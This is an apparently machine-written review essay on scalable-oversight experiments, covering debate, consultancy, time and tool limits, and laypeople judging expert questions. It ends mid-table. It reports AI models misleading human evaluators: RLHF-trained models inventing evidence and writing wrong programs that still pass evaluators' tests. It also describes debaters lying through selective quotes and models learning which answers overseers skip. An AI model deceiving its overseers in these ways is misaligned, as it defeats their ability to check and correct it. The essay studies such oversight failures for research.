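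Later results make the first two explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they only read a finished transcript, and that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Access to the story is the remaining explanation, but this comparison does not test it cleanly because the two sets of experiments also sampled their questions differently. A cleaner design would give the same transcripts to two groups of judges and let only one group read the story.

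Elasky and colleagues conclude from this pattern that some of the gains in hidden-text debates come from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Another result from Khan and colleagues, who compared ordinary debates with versions in which the debaters could only quote or could only argue, supports this. Model judges did worse with arguments alone, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie freely, and much better with quotes alone than with both. In this setting, the useful part of the debate was the competing quotes that the debaters found, and adding their reasoning made judges less accurate.

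The opponent still matters. Human consultants in the 2023 study quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, and revealed more of it overall, but their judges were less accurate. More evidence from one side was less useful than a smaller amount that someone else could contest. Still, a protocol that mainly helps the overseer find the relevant passage has little to offer an overseer who already has it. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that debate brought little or no gain on tasks with nothing hidden, and Kenton and colleagues found much the same.

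### Why hidden text can make debate look too good

The experimenters make sure that evidence for the correct answer exists. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and called it answerable and unambiguous. Nobody can filter this way the questions put to a superhuman system, and some may have no evidence that a person could recognise as decisive.

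The evidence needed to answer a question is also short. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, but their judges still needed only about a thousand characters of a story of nearly 28,000. Michael and colleagues point out that some knowledge may not reduce to short excerpts, such as the intuition an expert builds up over thousands of cases. An AI system could have a lot of such knowledge and may not be able to justify it with a few examples, even if it is trying to be honest.

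The experiments also guarantee that quotes are genuine. Outside the laboratory, a debater might cite a forged document, a fabricated dataset or an experiment that nobody has repeated. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a file but not that the file is truthful. This problem can't arise with a story, because its text is the only source of facts about it.

The judge also understands every quote, because the stories require no special knowledge. This probably helps explain why Michael and colleagues saw little sign of a problem that had spoiled earlier debates about physics, where debaters made arguments too complex to check.

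Finally, judges start close to even odds, so nearly any relevant sentence moves them in the right direction, and they have no mistaken opinion to give up. An overseer who was already right 80% of the time would have less to gain, and a confusing debate could lower their score. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges who begin with strong views. Carro and colleagues tested such judges on scientific topics with nothing hidden, and those judges scored far lower than judges in the hidden-story experiments. The tasks differ too much to say how much of that gap comes from the judges' starting beliefs.

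### Why hidden text can make debate look too bad

Selective quotation may reduce the overseer's accuracy more in these experiments than in real oversight. A judge who suspects that a debater has cut a sentence off before an important word can't check the source text. In many real oversight tasks the overseer could, since a company that asks a model to review its accounts still has the accounts. Selective quotation lowers accuracy in debate, but it lowers accuracy in consultancy more, so debate's advantage over consultancy comes out larger than it would if overseers could check the context.

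Some answers depend on the story as a whole. An overseer can't tell from two quotes whether a character slowly loses hope, and a dishonest debater can usually find two quotes that suggest the opposite. Khan and colleagues found that the right answer was hard to show with quotes in 26% of the debates that misled human judges. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so this difficulty contributed to errors in roughly 3% of all debates. Cross-examination could in theory handle such questions if the debaters broke their reading of the story into small steps, but the quote system doesn't let them do that.

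None of the three experiments let the overseer sample the source. Auditors routinely do this when they pull a few invoices at random, and the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory may look anywhere. Sampling would help more with some questions than others. An overseer who read five random 100-word paragraphs from the captain's story would have only about a 10% chance of landing on the warning, but would get a fair impression of whether the story is gloomy. Sampling would also discourage debaters from misrepresenting the general tone. It would be easy to add to the design, and it would show how much of the measured difficulty comes from not letting the overseer look at the source.

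Poor use of evidence by the honest debater also contributed to 46% of the errors in the human debates, and Michael and colleagues expect more capable debaters to make fewer such mistakes. Dishonest debaters would improve too, as they acknowledge, so accuracy would rise only if skill helps honest debaters more. The pixel experiment and Khan and colleagues' results on persuasiveness both suggest that it does, at least when evidence is short and genuine.

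### The experimenters' defence

Khan and colleagues chose to hide the stories from the judge after trying the alternatives. If the judge can see everything the debaters see, it can ignore the debate and answer the question itself, and the experiment measures little more than the judge's own ability. Hiding the text forces the judge to use the debate. It also lets researchers use their most capable model as the judge. Khan and colleagues thought this was important because weaker models reasoned about arguments too poorly for researchers to tell whether a change to the protocol had helped.

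The researchers also had trouble getting models to lie. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede or point out the error in its own argument. A judge who sees this will score nearly 100%, which makes the result worthless. Long stories contain enough ambiguous material for a model to argue plausibly for a wrong answer, so using them avoids this upward bias in judge accuracy.

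Michael and colleagues defend the gap as realistic as well as convenient, arguing that hiding the text more closely simulates a debate between systems that know far more than the judge. They note that the story is much too long to fit into the debate, as is the evidence behind a hard scientific question. The analogy is reasonable for questions that depend on looking things up but weaker for those that depend on working things out. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how their results would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning.

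If hiding the text forces judges to rely on the debate, there is good reason to expect a measurable effect, but no reason to expect one of the same size elsewhere. Khan and colleagues are fairly open about this. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence that the overseer can verify, with different tools for different subjects, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. But they add that stronger models may know things that the models can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. Nobody has yet built an equivalent of the quote checker for that sort of knowledge.

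## Limiting the overseer's time and tools

A person who has only five minutes to check a contract, or no calculator to check a sum, is still a competent adult. The experimenter can remove either handicap by lifting the time limit or providing a calculator. This makes the effect of each handicap easy to measure, because people can do the same task with and without it. It also means these gaps can be closed, whereas a gap with a superhuman system might persist.

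### What a deadline leaves intact

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 40-page lease lets the tenant leave after a year. The overseer has five minutes, and reading the whole lease would take more than an hour. One debater quotes a clause on page 31 that allows early departure. The other replies that a definition on page 3 restricts the clause to shops and offices. The overseer reads about six sentences on those two pages and knows the answer.

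The debate saved an hour's reading because the dispute ended in something the overseer understood. This is guaranteed when the overseer is limited only by a deadline, since they could carry out every step of the task with more time and can therefore check whichever step the debaters dispute. Cross-examination also requires that the judge can tell whether the last disputed step is right.

With a superhuman system, that step may be beyond the overseer's ability. One debater might call a drug safe because of a pattern in the trial data that no pharmacologist can recognise, and the other might deny that the pattern means anything. The overseer would have nothing to look up to settle the disagreement. No time limit can reproduce this situation, because cutting an overseer's time from five minutes to one makes mistakes more likely but doesn't make any single step harder to understand.

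Time limits understate how deep the capability gap could be. Success under a time limit shows that a protocol saves labour, but it tends to overstate how well the protocol would work on systems whose reasoning people can't follow.

### Oversight as a problem of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) presents scalable oversight as mostly a way to save labour. He accepts that a very powerful AI might take actions with subtle properties that people can't understand. But he thinks the more central case is one where an AI takes so many actions that nobody can afford to investigate them all, even though people would eventually understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough. A developer then has to set an oversight budget for each action, and a protocol is useful if it provides better oversight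 for the same money.

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 1,000 changes to its software every day, and ten people review them for eight hours each. The reviewers could understand any of the changes, but they have just under five minutes for each one. If a careful check takes an hour, they can check at most 80 changes carefully and must skim or skip the rest. A protocol that cut a careful check to 15 minutes would let them check up to 320.

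Shlegeris cares about this case mainly because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models, the first very powerful systems, which he thinks won't be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that would go unnoticed if the developer spent the whole project's budget on inspecting it, but very plausible that the action would be too subtle to catch with the budget each action actually gets. He concedes that the distinction disappears for some actions, because checking them would cost more than the entire project.

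If he is right, a time limit is the correct analogue of the real gap, and hiding the text is the choice that needs justifying. His view seems strongest for routine work in large volumes, such as the software changes above. In the discussion under the post, someone asked what it would mean to understand an AI's action, and the reply used the example of an AI that fixes a bug. The reviewer can read the new code, the tests and the record of everything the agent did, and can judge how good the fix is without knowing the best possible one.

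The view is weaker for a small number of very hard problems. The mathematician who couldn't follow OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems had the full text and no deadline. More time might still have helped him, but nobody knows how much, so an overseer in his position can't budget for it. How well the view holds therefore depends largely on whether the dangerous actions will resemble bug fixes or mathematical manuscripts.

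Shlegeris also separates two ways slow oversight can fail. It can have low throughput, meaning that a fixed budget buys few judgements, or high latency, meaning that each judgement takes a long time to arrive. Latency matters because an agent waiting for approval sits idle, and because training during use works worse when ratings come late. A timer on a single judge imposes both limits, although they have different remedies. A developer can meet a deadline by dividing the work among twenty reviewers, but that doesn't reduce the wage bill. An experiment would have to vary the number of judges as well as the time allowed to show which limit caused the errors.

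He points out that if larger models learn more from each example, developers may prefer to train them on a few very expensive judgements instead of the many cheap ones they buy now. An experiment that gives each judge three minutes would then exaggerate the shortage of time.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a naturally occurring time gap as it opened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

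By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as many lines to review.

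Reviewers responded by leaving more pull requests unreviewed or without comments, rather than by spending a little less time on everything. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. AI reviewers took on much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

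The reviewers at this company properly reviewed about as many changes as before and gave the rest a quick approval or no review. Laboratory time limits miss this behaviour because experimenters usually give every question the same few minutes. An experiment closer to the reviewers' situation would give overseers forty answers and one hour, and let them decide where to look. It would also test whether a model learns which of its answers the overseer will probably skip, a kind of judge hacking that a timer on each question can't reveal.

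Quality held up as far as He and colleagues could measure it. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss unnoticed defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The AI reviewers may do the job well, or the problems may not have surfaced yet. A laboratory experiment with an answer key could distinguish these explanations.

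The company is unusual in that it put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their productivity figures an upper bound for the industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports milder results for open-source projects, based on the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed around 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it.

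In the same analysis, the share of pull requests that received human review fell below 30% for contributors classed as fleet operators. But that share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from who these contributors are and how their projects work, and the rest may come from the volume that AI lets them produce.

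### Debates against the clock

Pang and colleagues used a time limit to identify the hard questions in QuALITY, which hurried readers tended to get wrong and unhurried readers tended to get right. The dataset therefore already includes a measured gap in accuracy between the two groups.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether debate could close that gap. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers, whether or not it was correct. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the story, each at most 250 characters long.

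The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. During those 90 seconds, they had access to the entire story of about 5,000 words, both arguments and all the snippets. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. When the clock ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to choose an answer.

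Other judges saw the story with the snippets but no arguments, or the story alone. Accuracy was highest with the snippets and no arguments and lowest with the story alone, so the snippets helped a little and the arguments added no further benefit. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had fooled hurried readers and that unhurried readers had judged the best decoy. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

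That experiment had no rebuttals, which might explain the result. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a round of them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They tried out 32 judges in a pilot and kept the best 16. Judges answered each question twice, first with the opening arguments and then with the counter-arguments as well. They had up to five minutes each time and could consult the story and the snippets throughout. In a comparison condition, judges had the story and snippets but no arguments.

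The judges could also abstain. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and under the second for a judge who was less than 75% sure. These are the results after the counter-arguments:

| What the judge could read | Payment scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and snippets | Abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
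| Story, snippets and arguments | Abstain below 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and snippets | Abstain below 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | Abstain below 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Among the answers judges gave, the arguments made no significant difference. Access to the story may explain both null results, but a time limit, unlike withholding the text, can also mask the value of help.

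### When the overseer has no time for the help

When a judge can read the story but has limited time, reading a debate leaves less time for the story, so the debate helps only if it teaches the judge more per minute than reading the story would. This tradeoff doesn't arise when the judge can't see the story.

The two arguments and six snippets in the one-turn experiment could total 2,500 characters, or about 430 words. Reading that much takes 107 seconds at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, but the judges had 90, so they could open the story only by skipping some of the material. The debates that Khan and colleagues staged between language models ran to 900 words, which take almost four minutes to read. A researcher who tested those debates with a three-minute limit could easily conclude that debate doesn't work, when in fact the judges hadn't finished reading. The time limit biases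 results downward, and the bias grows as the limit tightens.

The evidence that this happened in the two 2022 experiments is mixed. In the one-turn experiment, some pilot judges complained that 60 seconds wasn't enough to read the arguments, and Parrish and colleagues raised the limit. But accuracy barely changed between 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and tended to be slightly lower at 120 than at 90. In the main experiment, the median judge who saw arguments took only 57 seconds. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, the best judges spent a median of 117 seconds on the judgement that let them open the story, although they could have taken five minutes.

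So most of these judges stopped before the timer ran out. In the one-turn experiment, the pay may have mattered more than the timer, since workers earned 15 cents for each task and another 40 cents for each right answer, which gave them a reason to move on quickly. They spent only as long as they thought the question was worth. Busy reviewers do the same, so this is somewhat realistic, but it means that the time limit reported in a paper may not be what determined how long the judges spent.

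Of 91 judges who answered a survey after the one-turn experiment, 21 reported that they ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. These judges were about as accurate as those who read the arguments. Parrish and colleagues note that ignoring false arguments was sensible, though they hadn't intended judges to do so. An experiment can't test whether a protocol would help judges who ignore it.

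Some of the questions may also have been unsuitable. People who later rated the arguments noticed that many questions had one plainly right answer and one false one, but some asked about matters like a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible. More time would help less with these than with a factual question, such as who sent a letter.

An experimenter can test for the downward bias by giving judges several limits and checking whether the protocol's advantage grows as the limit relaxes. Parrish and colleagues came close to doing this in their pilots. The 2022 results are decent evidence that short written arguments add little for paid readers who have the source open and choose to hurry, but poor evidence about debates that a judge has time to read.

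### Three minutes with a trained persuader

The writers in these experiments earned bonuses for winning judges over, but nobody had trained a model on the judges' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer to that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using an automatic stand-in for the human rater, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

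For questions about QuALITY stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's choice between two answers. They saw the story, the question, both answers, and the model's argument. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The table gives the share of outputs that evaluators judged wrongly and the share of incorrect outputs that they accepted as correct.

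| Task | Judged wrongly, before training | After | Incorrect outputs accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rater trained on judgements of such questions | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, rater trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. In the worst case, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

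Wen and colleagues describe how the trained models achieved this. On the stories, their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their made-up evidence, such as invented statistics, became more believable. On the programs, the automatic rater rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. After the training, incorrect programs could pass all the tests the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on the tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

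This looks like judge hacking under a time limit, but it's unclear whether ordinary training would produce it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports two problems in the code for the story task that the original paper hadn't mentioned. The training cut each story off after 482 tokens, so in about 86–88% of cases the model had too little text to work out the answer. The automatic rater never saw the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to be convincing, not to be correct.

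Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general chat rater, using a newer model and giving both the model and the rater the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or the programming task. The programming setup also cut off some of the text, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect in that task. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

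In a reply included in an earlier version of the critique *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues explain that they withheld the story from the rater on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. But this replaces a time gap with a severe information gap. A reader with three minutes can at least look up one suspicious quote, and the chance of such a check makes inventing quotes less rewarding for a model. A rater that never sees the story can't catch any invented quotes, so the training rewarded fabrication more than real hurried readers would have.

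The human results are still informative, because they don't depend on how the model came to be persuasive. People who had the story in front of them for three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. Access to the story helped them much less than it would help a reader with half an hour. The study can't show how deception changes with the time allowed, since it used only one limit per task and had no group of evaluators without a limit. Wen and colleagues considered their limits decent but not generous, and they acknowledge that they didn't vary their evaluators' ability. More time might have removed most of the deception on the stories, where the answer key comes from unhurried readers, but less of it on the programs, where the evaluators also relied on a tool.

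### A calculator for one side

The programming evaluators had a tool, but the model still misled them because it had learned how people usually use the tool. Experimenters more often create a capability gap by giving a tool only to the model.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, limited the overseer's tools by denying it a calculator. Earlier experiments had weakened the overseer by hiding a text from it or by using a smaller model, and the researchers wanted to add a third kind of difference. They chose GSM8K, a dataset of school maths word problems, because a calculator is the natural tool for it. A model wrote a plausible wrong answer to each of 100 problems, and other models then argued for the right or the wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, without a calculator.

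They also proposed a different way to score a protocol. As an overseer who accepts everything a mostly truthful model says will score well on accuracy, they measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference, where the agent is the model under oversight:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

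Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the agent has argued for that. If $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$, so the agent does slightly better by being honest. If the judge believes every agent, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so training a model under that judge would not favor honesty.

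With this measure, researchers can compare protocols without deciding how often a consultant should lie. It can also score a judge who gets no help, since a model trained to agree with that judge would get a higher reward for whichever answer the judge already favoured. In their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which avoid infinite values. For a judge whose two probabilities add up to 1, the score is then $4p - 2$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer, so it runs from −2 to 2.

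| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored best. The unaided judge's score corresponds to an average probability of 81% for the right answer, and the scores for the two versions in which the debaters argue simultaneously correspond to 85% and 86%. This gain is modest and comes from 100 questions and one judge. The poor result for consultancy is more striking, because it suggests that the judge did much worse when it could question a lone adviser than when it just read the adviser's argument. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation left the judge open to manipulation. However, they also gave the consultants a different prompt, telling them that it didn't matter whether their answer or their arguments were correct, and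 this could account for some of the difference.

Sudhir and colleagues also report that debates between more capable agents gave a stronger incentive to be truthful. They measure capability by the score an agent can expect if it tends to choose whichever answer scores better. In a simultaneous debate, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on, so the measures of capability and incentive both come from a single probability, and both rise as it moves further above 50%. The relationship is therefore partly built into the definitions. The plot also contains only five agents, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with a much stronger one.

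The experiment is an even weaker test of a tool gap. Only two of the five agents had a calculator, and the published scores don't separate them from the rest. The judge was also a weaker model than the debaters, so they differed in general ability as well as tools.

The wrong answers made the calculator even less relevant. Sudhir and colleagues told the model that wrote these answers to make conceptual mistakes and avoid arithmetic slips, since debaters with calculators would be unlikely to slip in arithmetic. In one such problem, Mira picked 36 apples on Monday, 4 fewer than on Tuesday, so she picked 36 + 40 = 76 in all. Somebody who misreads the problem will get 36 + 32 = 68. The calculator confirms both sums, so the dispute is about what "4 fewer than on Tuesday" means, and the judge needs no tool to settle it.

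### How a tool gap can mislead in both directions

A better-designed experiment would make the tool matter, but people can often repeat what a tool did. If a debater claims that 17 × 243 = 4,131, the overseer can check this by hand or with a calculator. An overseer who doubts a search result can open the page, and one who doubts a program's output can run the program again.

An overseer without the tool can still benefit from a record of its use. The software that runs the debate could show the overseer what the debater typed and what the calculator returned, much as the quote checker confirms that a passage is in the story. A debater could still choose a misleading calculation but couldn't invent its result. The tool gap would then work much like an information gap with verified quotes and have the same upward bias. A superhuman system's advantage might instead lie in its own judgement,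 which leaves no record that an overseer could check.

Some tools produce results that are hard to check. An overseer can't easily repeat a simulation that ran on thousands of processors for a month, or a laboratory experiment that used up the only sample, and an opponent could do so only with similar resources. These tools suit researchers who want the capability gap to persist during the debate, though they are much more expensive to experiment with than a calculator.

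Taking tools away from the overseer also makes an oversight protocol look worse than it would be in practice, because real overseers will have those tools. A person reviewing an AI's accounts will have a spreadsheet, and a programmer will be able to run the code. If a judge without a calculator accepts a false sum, the experiment counts an error that wouldn't occur in an office. These errors don't show whether the overseer could have followed the reasoning.

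AI assistants are the most important of these tools and the hardest to classify. AI already reviewed 84% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a realistic overseer there is a person with an assistant. Unlike a calculator, an assistant may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, particularly if both come from the same developer. Giving the overseer an assistant could therefore close the gap or only make the overseer more confident.

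For this reason, the fairest baseline for a tool gap is probably an overseer who has every tool that people in that job normally use, including an ordinary AI assistant. If debate can't beat that baseline, it adds nothing to what the overseer could already do. If the debaters need an advantage, the experimenter can give them tools that the overseer would not have in practice, such as far more computing power. The overseer could still understand every step. A layperson's handicap is different, because they can fail an expert's question even with hours to spare and the whole web to search.

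## Giving expert questions to laypeople

Someone who has never studied law can read every document in a contract dispute, search the web for an hour and still not know which side should win. An experimenter who gives laypeople questions like this doesn't have to hide anything from them. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to stay hard for skilled people from other fields, even with plenty of time and web access.

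In a small test in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), ten laypeople answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They could search the web for about 20 minutes per question but couldn't use AI. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%, and specialists had verified the answers. The laypeople averaged 73%, so searching closed a little under half the gap between guessing and the specialists' answers. More time might have closed more of it, but this gap is clearly harder to close than the one between people who have and haven't read a story.

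Individual scores varied widely around the average. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, and another two scored 50% and 58%. A group of "laypeople" can therefore include some who are almost good enough not to need an oversight protocol and others whom the web hardly helps.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave participants two sets of four-option questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions from high school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, whose questions are about a story that participants couldn't read in full within the five-minute limit.

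For each set, a data-labelling company supplied five people. Each answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and then a different 100 alone, without web search. They could ask the model anything and could reset the conversation to clear its earlier answers. The results cover only four people in each group, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each who did too well without help.

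| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, no help | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% (estimate) | 93.5% |

The votes gave more weight to confident answers. The expert score for MMLU is the dataset creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would do, while the expert score for QuALITY comes from readers without a time limit.

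People assisted by the model did much better than either the people or the model alone. Their performance gap recovered, the share of the distance to the experts that they closed, was 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. But a participant who copied the model's best answers without reading them would have recovered 0.26 and 0.41 respectively, so part of any such score is credit for deferring to the model.

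The participants checked the model's answers rather than just copying them. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

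These checks did not always work. On the 84 exam questions where the group's vote was close to certain, the group was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little about the subject to object.

The two excluded people had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the model. Keeping them would have broken the sandwiching design, but Bowman and colleagues admit that removing them makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

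### What the participants already knew

Bowman and colleagues credited part of the success to the participants' questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this on the original transcripts in the published version of *Confirmation Bias*. On the MMLU questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Those who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

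Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This works because people and models can answer different questions correctly, and it doesn't require the ability to judge the model's arguments.

A rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows the answer to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. If they instead take the answers to the rest from a model that is right 57% of the time, they will score 43 plus about 32, or roughly 75%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%. The assumptions are too rough to expect so close a match, since people are often unsure what they know, and the model probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard.

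The benefit shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would add only about two points to its score. They would add nothing if the model erred only on questions they couldn't answer either, and an overseer of a superhuman system would need to catch those errors.

The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably talk to the model for longer when a question is hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if talking helped. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. They point out that the rule would have been useless there, because nobody already knew the stories.

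### Two experiments on harder questions

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few laypeople could answer, in the same four fields of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two options apiece. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chat model, for about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was right on three of each participant's four questions.

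Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. Anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, in effect a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference wasn't significant.

The cases where the model was wrong are more informative because they are where oversight is needed. Each of the 192 participants had one such case, and 72 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 correct answers came from slips, rule-breaking, prior knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, the participant had gotten the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

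Participants caught about one error in five by questioning the model themselves, a method that relied on the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that lies competently, or one that is wrong but consistent. Reading arguments for both sides made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, which is some evidence in favour of debate, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

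Their main experiment gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes checking them on the web. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

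The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. The ten people described earlier, who worked on the same questions with the web and no AI, also scored 73%. None of these groups did better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and still more confident after researching it, even when it was wrong. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong legal answer can contain many true statements about the law, and a layperson who checks a few and finds them correct will trust the conclusion more.

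The suggested questions didn't prevent this, partly because many of them were poor. Where GPT-4 had given a wrong answer, specialists judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their research still made them more confident in wrong ones.

These experiments tested two simple kinds of help, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about stronger protocols, such as multi-round debates. But their baseline was open consultancy, which is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy. They knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

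### Judges who already have an opinion

Recchia's participants formed their bias during the experiment, by reading the model's answer, whereas Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people who already had strong views. They surveyed 650 candidates and selected 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These 68 people judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

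In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds. In the consultancies, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. Each judge gave an answer before and after the debate or consultancy.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
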